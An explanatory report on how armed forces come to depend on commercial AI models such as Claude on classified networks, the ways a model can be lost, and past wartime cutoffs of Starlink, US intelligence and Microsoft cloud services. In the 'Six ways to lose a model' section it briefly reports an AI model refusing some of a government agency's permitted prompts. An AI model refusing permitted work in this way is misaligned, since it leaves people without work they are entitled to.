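# Military dependence on commercial AI models and the risks of removing one in use

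## How a commercial AI model is installed on a military network, and how it can be lost

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now do part of their analysis, planning and targeting with AI models that private companies build and sell. Most of these are large language models, which take in text and produce text, and so can summarise reports, translate, write computer code or answer questions about documents. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models. Few companies can make one, so a defence ministry that wants one usually buys it. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

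A military can also lose a model it has bought. The supplier (the company that built the model) may retire it or leave the contract, a government may forbid its use, or the hardware it runs on may fail. How much work stops then depends on how the installation is put together, because the model is only one part of it and several organisations maintain the rest.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an intelligence analyst has two hundred reports about a port and wants to know which ships left it last week. The analyst types the question into an application that a contractor built and maintains. The application checks which records the analyst may see and searches the databases for relevant reports. It then combines those reports, the question and about a page of standing instructions into a single text, called the prompt. The instructions cover which format to use, how to cite a report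 and what to answer if the reports don't settle the question.

The contractor's engineers and experienced users in the unit each write some of the standing instructions. They also link prompts, data connections and calls to the model into a chain called a workflow. For example, the model might summarize the results of a search, compare the summary with the previous day's, and use the comparison to draft a report. The government owns the intelligence data that pass through the workflow.

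The application sends the finished prompt to a hosting service, which runs the model on specialised processors and returns the resulting text. A cloud company usually owns and maintains this layer. The network is the lowest layer. Secret material requires a classified network, which the government has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the public internet.

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir described an installation of this kind, which gave US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, supplied the application, its AI Platform. The application accessed Claude through SageMaker, a managed service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Claude ran in a secure environment that Palantir operated with support from AWS. The environment was accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers data up to one level below top secret (SiliconANGLE,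 2024). Three companies and a government department therefore each maintained part of what an analyst would have seen as a single tool.

AWS's *Data protection*, the documentation for its model-hosting service Bedrock, describes how AWS copies each supplier's software into accounts that its own staff own and operate. The supplier cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. The customer remains responsible for its own content and security settings. The page covers Bedrock in general, not military installations, but the court found the same division of labour at the Pentagon, where Anthropic hands over the model and cannot see what the department asks it.

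The model's place in the software stack also limits what the military loses if the model is removed. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to weapons. If she is right, removing Claude would stop the reading and summarising but leave the databases and weapons as they were.

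### What the weights are, and why a copy keeps running

The model itself consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a comparatively small program that uses them. During training the supplier's computers adjust the weights again and again until the model predicts text well. Then the supplier freezes them. To answer a prompt, the program turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and arrives at a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts over. In symbols, it computes

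p(next fragment | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together. Answering a question leaves θ exactly as it was, and no step of the calculation requires a message to the supplier. Anyone who holds the weights and the program, and has enough processors, can run the model.

A model's weights are files that can be moved from one place to another. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model, after the machine had moved to a classified network. An OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

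A deployed model is a fixed version that runs on the customer's systems in daily use. Once deployed at the Pentagon, Claude does not degrade or change on its own. The government began its case by alleging that Anthropic had something close to a kill switch, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed model.

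Faults in an isolated model also stay there until the supplier provides a new version. Ordinary software can be patched, but to fix Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one entirely. Before a new version goes into use, the cloud host and the department test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. The department also relies on Anthropic for support. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its security-cleared engineers can reach a deployed model only with the department's permission and under the department's oversight. A military that falls out with its supplier can therefore keep the model it has, but it gets no better version and no help from the people who know the model best.

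All of this applies to a copy installed inside the customer's network. If users instead connect to a model on servers the supplier controls, the supplier can cut them off immediately.

### Why approval covers the whole system

A commercial AI model needs approval before it can be used on a military network. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) requires assessment and authorisation for all US Department of Defense systems, including AI. (The department is also known as the Pentagon and, since 2025, as the Department of War.) This approval is called an authorisation to operate. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it under *security authorization (to operate)* as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to accept the risk explicitly.

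The approval covers a whole system, which under NIST's *information system boundary* means every component inside a defined boundary, excluding connected systems that have their own approvals. According to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the approval process for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials accredit people, processes and technology together, for one specific mission. Using the same software in a different mission currently requires a separate approval, even if the software is on an approved list or another program has authorisation for it. Program managers and contractors often assume that either of these clears a product for their own use.

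The official who accepts the risk has to know who will use the model, what it can read and where its answers go, because these affect how much harm a mistake or an intrusion can do. A model that summarises press reports can leak very little. A mistake or an intrusion would do far more harm if the same model could read the names of informants or write to a database that other units trust.

The rule both helps and hinders anyone replacing a model. The Pentagon's guide allows a model to inherit security measures from the infrastructure beneath it, so a replacement on the same host does not need everything checked again. It also mentions an "Assess Only" route, a lighter process than full authorisation. But the new model is still a changed component inside the boundary, and somebody has to test the combination. How long that takes is hard to establish. Carroll searched public and internal government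 repositories for data on approval times and found no benchmarks for the process as a whole or for any stage of it. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. A new supplier may also need clearance as a company, and that vetting took 18 months for Anthropic.

The Department of War has since made reusing assessments across systems part of its approach to cybersecurity. Carroll judges that this reuse has so far fallen short of its purpose.

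### Six ways to lose a model

The causes of loss differ in who acts, how much notice users get and what they have left afterwards. The table describes a model on an isolated network by default and notes where a connected service fares worse.

| Cause of the loss | Warning | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Outage: hardware, hosting or network fails | None | All layers, after repair |
| Refusal: the model runs but declines a task | None; the user finds out on asking | All layers, for every other task |
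| Retirement: the supplier ends a version | Usually weeks or months | The isolated copy, without support; a connected service ends on the date |
| Withdrawal by the supplier | Whatever the contract grants | The isolated copy, though perhaps not the right to use it; a connected service can stop at once |
| Withdrawal by the supplier's government | Possibly hours | Models outside the order; an isolated copy still works, if the law lets anyone run it |
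| Ban by the user's own government | From none to several months | Application, data, host and network; the weights still work, but nobody may use them |

A model's refusals are easy to overlook because the system still appears to be working normally. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice or negligence. Anthropic says standard versions may also refuse to handle classified material, which is partly why it trained separate models for national-security customers. On an isolated network, a refusal that comes from training is built into the model's weights. Users can try rewording the prompt, but if that fails they need a different version.

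A supplier that withdraws from an isolated deployment can influence the customer mainly through the contract. Anthropic's limits on military use were only contractual, and the court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. An orderly exit still depends on the supplier's cooperation. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic offered to keep providing models and engineers through a transition, for as long as the government permitted. A less willing supplier could leave its customer with a working copy of the model but no support.

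A government order can lead a supplier to withdraw a model with less notice than a contract would give. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 the company received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both for all customers, including Americans, but left its other models running. An allied military that relied on either model through Anthropic's service would have had no time to prepare, and no earlier dispute with the supplier to suggest that it might lose access.

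When the user's own government orders the removal, the amount of notice depends on the legal route. An agency can end the contract for convenience, as with any purchase. Two US statutes also let the Secretary of Defense exclude a company as a supply chain risk. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the company has 30 days to object, unless the Secretary finds an urgent national security interest and acts sooner. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Secretary must consult within the department, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress, but does not have to give the company a hearing first.

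These safeguards protect the supplier and, in the second statute, Congress. The analysts get only as much time as the order allows. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked Claude the same day, while the Pentagon ordered a phase-out (a removal with a deadline), giving its components 180 days to remove the products.

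### Dependence, continuity risk and harm

Arguments about military AI often conflate dependence, continuity risk and harm. Dependence refers to which tasks currently need the model and whether anything else could do them. It is most severe when a unit relies on one company's model and has no approved alternative ready for the same work, which is called single-supplier dependence. Continuity risk is the chance that a mission suffers because a tool it relies on changes or becomes unavailable. Harm is the damage itself, such as a warning that arrives too late or a misread report that sends a patrol to the wrong village.

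A rough formula helps to keep them apart. As long as losses are rare, the continuity risk over a year is about

R ≈ p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p₆h₆

with one term for each cause in the table. Here p is the chance that the loss occurs during the year, and h is the chance that it harms the mission before the fallback takes over, the fallback being whatever method, human or automated, steps in for the model.

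A team that rarely uses a model can face more risk from losing it than a team that uses it constantly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their model this year. The first uses it for every report it writes but keeps a second approved model with tested prompts, so only one loss in fifty would do damage. Its risk of damage is 0.2 per cent. The second uses the model only for one overnight translation, but a commander acts on that translation each morning and no human translator is on call. Half of all losses would do damage, so its risk is 5 per cent, twenty-five times that of the first team.

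The formula leaves out how bad the harm would be, which has to be judged for each mission. It also doesn't cover whether a removal is justified, since a government may have good reasons to ban a model and still put a mission at risk by doing so. A partial loss also counts. If a new version of a model writes dates in a different order, a workflow that reads those dates may keep running and produce wrong answers, which can be worse than producing no answers.

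The guide to the Pentagon's approval process notes that AI systems have availability requirements, because troops may need their output in time to act on it, and it ties the required level to the system's mission. This rating helps estimate h, because a mission that cannot wait for the system's output is more likely to suffer before a fallback takes over. The rating cannot be used to estimate p, which depends largely on contracts, export law and the relations between a company and two governments.

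## 2022 to 2025: commercial services cut off from armed forces in wartime

Before the US government turned against Claude in 2026, armed forces had already lost other commercial services during wars. Satellite internet failed over part of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the US government stopped supplying Ukraine with intelligence and satellite images, and that September Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit. Only the Israeli case involved AI, but all three give some idea of how such losses happen and how much harm they do.

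### Starlink over Kherson, 2022

Starlink is a satellite internet service from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine asked Musk for it two days after Russia invaded in February 2022. Front-line troops soon used it to reach their commanders, drone crews used it to send video, and long-range artillery units used it to aim.

Three people familiar with the order told Reuters (2025) that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including the Kherson region. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals, and the troops had no warning. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. Panicked Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon but got few explanations.

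Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. A signals specialist in the region remembered it lasting several hours, while a drone expert remembered several days. At the time, the Financial Times quoted a person overseeing dozens of terminals, who said some that were offline on a Friday in early October were working again by Sunday morning. The three may have been describing different places or different outages.

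A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav. Ukraine still succeeded in the campaign, later retaking both Beryslav and the city of Kherson. None of the witnesses mentioned a substitute for the lost link. The signals specialist said anyone using Starlink to watch the front "pretty much would be blind".

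SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. Other explanations circulated in 2022. Western officials told the Financial Times that Russian jamming could account for some of the outages, but Ukrainian officials doubted it because service had returned within hours of the newspaper's first report. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine defenders reported outages of Starlink devices on frontline* quoted a Ukrainian charity coordinator who was sure that Starlink was limiting coverage to keep Russian troops from using it.

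The accounts of three people who knew of the order are more credible than a denial without details. The three also told Reuters that coverage had previously reached Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia. If so, the advancing troops did not lose service just because they had left the coverage area. The motive is less certain, but the three believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation.

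A separate story about Crimea, often confused with this one, was partly wrong. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said he switched off Starlink coverage as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Darcy reported in *An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves* that Isaacson then withdrew the claim, saying that coverage had not reached Crimea and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. The corrected versions still don't fully agree. Musk wrote that Starlink had never been active there, while the Washington Post's correction said he had disabled it near the coast before the attack. In both versions, the Ukrainians planned an operation that relied on a service whose limits they did not know.

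A third Starlink episode shows the effect of a warning. On 24 October 2022, some 1,300 Ukrainian military terminals went offline over unpaid bills, according to Marquardt and Lyngaas in *Ukraine suffered a comms outage when 1,300 SpaceX satellite units went offline*. SpaceX charged $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million a month in total. Ukraine had expected the problem and asked Britain to pay, but the two countries' ministries agreed that other military needs came first. Ukraine therefore rotated the terminals out before the cut to limit the damage. Even so, a person briefed on the outage called it a "huge problem".

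In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. During the negotiations a senior official had told Marquardt and Lyngaas that the department wanted commitments in writing "because we worry he'll change his mind", referring to Elon Musk. A contract can reduce that risk, but it can't prevent technical failures. In July 2025 a software problem took Starlink down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that service was down along the entire front.

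### American intelligence and satellite images, March 2025

In the second case, a government made the decision. On 28 February 2025 Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office. On 3 March Trump ordered a pause in military aid, according to a report to Congress by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025). On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that Trump had also asked for a pause in intelligence sharing, according to Semafor's *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* (2025). Some intelligence sharing may have stopped before anyone announced the pause. According to the Daily Herald, a Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region said he had received his last American coordinate for a long-range drone strike on 3 March.

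The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also suspended Ukraine's access to its portal for commercial satellite images, as it confirmed to Breaking Defense in *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). More than 55 partner countries use the portal, which shares images that the US government has bought from private companies. Users got notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025).

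Two Ukrainian officers told Shuster, for the Time magazine article *Hundreds of Dead*, that Maxar, the satellite company that hosts the portal, had stopped sending images. Maxar replied that the US government had suspended the accounts in the government's own programme, and told Breaking Defense that its other customers' programmes had not changed. Industry sources added that Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies. Ukraine had therefore lost a subscription that Washington paid for, and could in principle buy its own to replace it, which it could not have done if the companies had been forbidden to sell.

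The interruption was short. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the United States agreed to resume aid and intelligence after talks in Jeddah on 11 March. The next day, portal users told the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi that their access was coming back, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

How much harm the pause did in about a week is disputed. Five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers told Shuster that it had helped Russia advance and had led to the deaths of many Ukrainian soldiers. One put the number of dead in the hundreds. They said the effects were worst in Kursk, where Ukraine was holding a strip of Russian territory. Ukraine could no longer detect bombers taking off inside Russia, and its American HIMARS rocket launchers no longer had the satellite intelligence needed to hit command posts far behind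 the front.

Soldiers and commanders along the front, including an artilleryman fighting in Kursk, gave a calmer account in the Kyiv Independent's *‘We will adapt’ — Ukraine’s soldiers say after US intel cut* (2025). They reported little or no effect from the cut because they relied on their own drones, reconnaissance patrols and Delta, a Ukrainian system that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield. Ukraine also had images from a satellite it had crowdfunded, and France kept sharing intelligence.

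Distance explains much of the disagreement. A unit's own drones cover the ground in front of it but cannot see an airfield deep inside Russia. The retired officer Viktor Kevliuk explained to the newspaper that air defence suffered for this reason. Ukraine usually keeps its long-range radars off so that Russia cannot locate them, and crews switch them on when satellites warn of a launch. Without that warning, a crew must either leave the radar on, where Russia can find it, or switch it on late, and civilians in the cities bear much of the risk.

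The death toll is harder to accept because it comes from one unnamed official who did not say how he arrived at it. Ukraine's defences in Kursk collapsed on 8 and 9 March, but Russian troops had broken the line north-west of the town of Sudzha and brought the only supply road under fire before Washington's decision, according to *Collapse of Ukrainian defences in Kursk region*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. OSW considers the effect of the pause an open question. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the Washington Examiner he was "pretty confident" that the cut-off had hastened the Ukrainian withdrawal (*Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*, 2025). The cut-off probably sped up the loss of a position that was already failing, but nobody has shown how many deaths resulted.

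Outside help came too slowly to make much difference. European agencies tried to fill the gap, but two Ukrainian officers told Shuster that the agencies would need time to deploy and were unlikely to match American capabilities soon. Sweden had promised two radar aircraft that could have supplied some of the missing intelligence, but they had reportedly not arrived. Ukraine had also lost the foreign specialists who helped process satellite intelligence at headquarters in Kyiv, according to a source close to the general staff.

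Some of the harm may have outlasted the pause. US European Command told the inspector general that Ukraine may have rationed key munitions because it feared a long interruption, and that worry about future pauses could lead it to hold back again. The same reasoning applies to any supply that a force no longer trusts. During the pause, the command kept receiving equipment meant for Ukraine and stored it at depots across Europe, so deliveries restarted quickly.

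### Microsoft and Unit 8200, September 2025

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that it had hired a law firm to review the allegations, and said that its standard terms of service prohibited such use.

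On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had not opened any of the customer's files during the review. It relied on business records, which showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith credited the Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not get itself. A supplier may therefore learn enough from business records and press reports to cut off a customer whose activity it cannot see directly.

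Microsoft staff had also protested against the company's work with the Israeli military, and The New Arab reported that a dozen had lost their jobs or faced arrest afterwards. Smith attributed the decision to the company's terms of service and its policy against mass surveillance. It is hard to tell what part the protests played.

The unit had fifty days between the first article and the shut-off. It seems to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to extracts from the Guardian's reporting at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented.

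None of these accounts mentions an Israeli operation that failed or slowed down as a result, though some may have, since an intelligence unit has little reason to disclose its difficulties. But the unit had an early warning, data it could copy, and at least one other large company selling much the same service. Smith set no date for restoring the subscriptions and said Microsoft would continue working to protect Israel from cyberattacks.

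### Allies that buy American AI

On 25 March 2025, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) and the American company Palantir completed the purchase of a NATO version of the Maven Smart System, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). This was two weeks after the United States agreed to resume sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Maven is Palantir's AI software for military intelligence analysis and targeting. NATO bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

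Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the purchase took six months, among the fastest in NATO's history, and that Palantir was the only bidder considered. Nine member countries were already using Maven. By August, staff at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, a training centre in Norway, were learning the system so they could build it into NATO exercises, the centre reported in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Janes reported that the system was running at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at a command in the Netherlands, and quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying users were still "at the foothills" of understanding what it could do. NATO has listed large language models among Maven's applications.

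Buying from a single bidder saves time, but it leaves no runner-up with a partly evaluated product if the first choice fails. Palantir's 2024 installation for US agencies used a language model from Anthropic. If the NATO version works the same way, the alliance also relies on Anthropic, with which it may have no contract.

An ally can lose an American system in two ways. The company may withdraw it, as SpaceX and Microsoft did with theirs, or the US government may cut it off, either by ordering the company to stop or by ending access that the government itself provides, as it did with Ukraine's satellite images. The second happened with AI in June 2026, when an export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service. Unlike its allies, the US can write the export rules, but its military also has to worry about its suppliers. When Musk fell out with Trump in 2025 and threatened to retire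 a spacecraft that carries American astronauts, NASA's lawyers had to work out whether the threat counted as notice to end the contract, Reuters reported.

The distinction affects which backup is worth paying for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one company has a 3 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, and that there is a 4 per cent chance of a US order covering all American suppliers. If these events are independent, an ally with one American supplier loses its model with probability

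1 − (0.97 × 0.96) ≈ 6.9 per cent.

A second American supplier, approved and ready, lowers the chance of losing both to about 4.1 per cent. A third would barely help, because the government order would affect all three. A foreign backup with a 5 per cent chance of failing independently would lower the chance of losing both to about 0.3 per cent. This assumes that the foreign model can do the work, which may not be true for the most demanding tasks, and that the American and foreign models would not fail for a shared reason.

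By mid-2025, European governments had begun to consider the risk of depending on a single commercial satellite service, and their approaches differed. Poland combined Starlink with other military and commercial systems and accepted the higher cost. "In wartime, you want redundancy", its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters. Britain's defence ministry had fewer than 1,000 Starlink terminals and kept sensitive military communications off them, and Spain's navy used the service only for its crews' leisure. Italy was considering Starlink for secure government and defence communications, but a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views said the country needed assurances that nobody could shut off the service or read the data. The European Union was working on GOVSATCOM, a scheme to pool satellite capacity from member states and industry.

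These policies were easiest for countries that did not yet need the service in battle. Ukraine was also looking for alternatives, but a senior official told Reuters that they took time and money, while Starlink already worked. The nearest European competitor, OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in low orbit, compared with more than 7,900 for SpaceX. Paying for Starlink did not give a country control over it. Poland had bought about half the terminals in Ukraine and paid for their subscriptions, but SpaceX decided where Starlink worked.

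In the same year, NATO made the opposite choice on AI and moved towards a single American contractor. Its staff were still learning the system in August 2025, so the alliance had not yet built much work on it. Testing an alternative is easiest at this stage, because every new workflow adds something that a replacement would have to reproduce.

### From a satellite link to an installed model

A Starlink terminal depends on SpaceX's satellites, so it stops working as soon as the company turns off coverage. A supplier can cut off an AI model that runs on its own servers in the same way, but it cannot cut off a copy installed on an isolated military network.

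An installed copy of a model is more like Ukraine's rocket launchers in March 2025. Ukraine still had the launchers and could fire them, but it no longer received the intelligence that made them useful at long range. An installed model also keeps running after its supplier leaves, but it gradually becomes outdated. Its users therefore have time to prepare a replacement, unlike the troops at Beryslav.

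None of the three cases involved a ban by the user's own government, so Ukrainian and Israeli forces were free to keep using whatever they still held. Such a ban would take that advantage away.

Ukraine's experience with fallbacks applies to AI. The drones, Delta, satellite and French intelligence that helped in the first days of March 2025 were already in daily use. Help that had yet to deploy and Swedish aircraft that had yet to arrive came too late for a pause of about a week. A second AI model that exists only as an option in a contract would also come too late for a pause that short.

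Unit 8200's quick move is a poorer guide to replacing a language model. A recording is the same file on Amazon's servers as on Microsoft's, but two language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so somebody has to check the work again after a switch. Going back to the original model may also be slow. Ukraine's image portal needed only its accounts reactivated, but if engineers have removed a model from a classified network, they have to reinstall, reconnect and test it before anyone can rely on it again.

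## November 2024 to January 2026: how the Pentagon came to rely on one model

In 2025, while NATO's staff were learning Maven, Americans who used the same software were making Claude part of their daily work. By January 2026, Claude was apparently the only frontier model in regular use on the Pentagon's classified networks, although the department had also signed contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals.

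### From a cloud agreement to daily use

In 2023, Anthropic began arranging the partnerships and security approvals that government work requires, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government. In 2024, the company worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a top-secret environment.

That November, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS installed the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on a network for secret data. To promote the installation, Anthropic and Palantir pointed to an American insurer that had used Claude and Palantir's platform to build 78 AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). A process that had taken the insurer two weeks now took three hours.

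In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for customers who work in classified environments. Agencies were already using them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). These models refused classified material less often and were better at reading intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages that matter to the agencies. Anthropic's government contracts also let agencies use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which its civilian customers may not do.

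On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's two-year agreement covered prototypes, some of them trained further on the department's data. It was the company's first direct agreement with the office, and Anthropic said the work consisted of scoping out possible uses. Analysts on classified networks still used Claude through Palantir. The four companies had similar contracts, but only Anthropic's model was in the software the military used for intelligence and targeting.

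*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and that Palantir claims the number has doubled every six months for over two years. At that rate, Maven would have had about 50,000 users by January 2026. Not all of them used its language-model features, but two people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that over the previous year Claude and Maven together had come into daily use across most of the military (reprinted in The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026).

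Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, had lost a major AI supplier before. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir took its place soon afterwards.

### What Claude did on the classified networks

Most of Maven's AI for images is separate from Claude. Computer-vision models find possible targets in drone video and satellite pictures and draw boxes around them. Claude worked mainly with text, through tools in Palantir's AI Platform. CSIS describes three of these tools. One answers questions about documents a user uploads, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build and test automated functions without writing code. Maven also has a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which runs on a language model.

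Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of the vision models' detections and identify patterns over time. Language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action.

According to TechInformed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning, modelling and simulation, and cyber operations among Claude's classified uses. In its complaint, Anthropic added software engineering for offensive and defensive cyber operations, which it said Claude could carry out autonomously. It is less clear how much software Claude wrote for the Pentagon, and CSIS found no public statement on whether the government or its contractors had used it to write Maven's code.

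Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, described a more modest role for Claude. She told Scientific American that the department used it more like a chatbot than an agent free to act on its own, and only in certain places within a classified environment, with no connection to weapons. Anthropic's complaint describes what Claude can do in defence work, so it does not necessarily contradict Kahn's account of how the department was using it.

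A model that isn't connected to weapons can still affect who gets attacked. Commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles and orders the strike without leaving the program. A person makes each choice but may not know to look for a school next to the radar station if a summary leaves it out.

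Estimates of Claude's importance to such software vary. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people at Palantir who said that language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of a customised application. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both could be true, since a small part of a program can do the slowest part of the job. If the official is right, a unit that lost its language model would still have a working system, but would choose targets at about a fifth of the speed.

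### Why no second model was ready

Claude was not the only frontier model approved to run on classified infrastructure. In May 2024, six months before the Palantir announcement, Microsoft placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated top-secret cloud for the Pentagon, where it awaited accreditation, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Microsoft (2025) announced approval for its top-secret cloud the following January. In April it also received approval for Pentagon work at Impact Level 6, so its OpenAI service could handle government data at every classification level.

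Even so, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) described Claude as having been, until recently, the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models had an approved host but were not approved for use in the software that analysts used. Authorisation covers a particular system and mission, so Microsoft's approval did not clear GPT-4 for use in Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI work, later recalled asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to help get its models running as soon as possible, which suggests that they were not already doing the same work as Claude.

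Integrating models into classified systems was slow. Michael said he could not simply turn on a few other models, because connecting to those systems takes a lot of work, and that Google still had to build infrastructure for classified networks. Palantir's commercial customers could choose from a catalogue of models, but its classified customers had far fewer options.

Anthropic had also put more effort into this market. On the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), Michael said the company sold Claude to the commands responsible for the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific and to several intelligence agencies. It also sent "forward-deployed engineers", who work alongside a customer's staff and build tools with them. As a result, he said, Claude became "very sticky to the workflows". He thought Anthropic's rivals lagged mainly in serving the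 government, not necessarily in the quality of their models.

Tiron reported that defence personnel had also come to favour Claude Gov because it was easy to use. Anyone who had built prompts or workflows around it would have had to redo that work to switch, so a rival would have had to offer a large enough improvement to justify the effort.

Michael also blamed the Biden administration, which he said had used an executive order to pick a few winners, including Anthropic. That explains little about why the Pentagon lacked a second model, because OpenAI's model was in a top-secret cloud while Biden was president, and the Trump administration gave all four companies contracts in July 2025.

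### GenAI.mil and the dispute over terms

On unclassified networks, the Pentagon moved towards several suppliers. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a generative AI portal, with a government version of Google's Gemini as the first of several planned models, according to the War Department (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported that the portal was open to about three million military and civilian staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced it in an email to the workforce, and posters went up around the Pentagon. The portal later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

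Staff could use GenAI.mil for tasks such as research and writing documents, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). The platform could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. An analyst working with secret reports therefore could not fall back on it and would have needed another model on the classified network.

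Anthropic began negotiating to join the portal as well in autumn 2025, and the department asked it to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it largely agreed but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Later that year the department extended its demand to every use of Claude, including existing uses on classified networks.

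Michael had been unhappy with the existing terms since taking over the AI portfolio in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication, that he had found 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. Anthropic offered exceptions for some of the scenarios he raised, such as a drone swarm attacking a base at night. Michael replied that he could not predict every exception a department of three million people would need.

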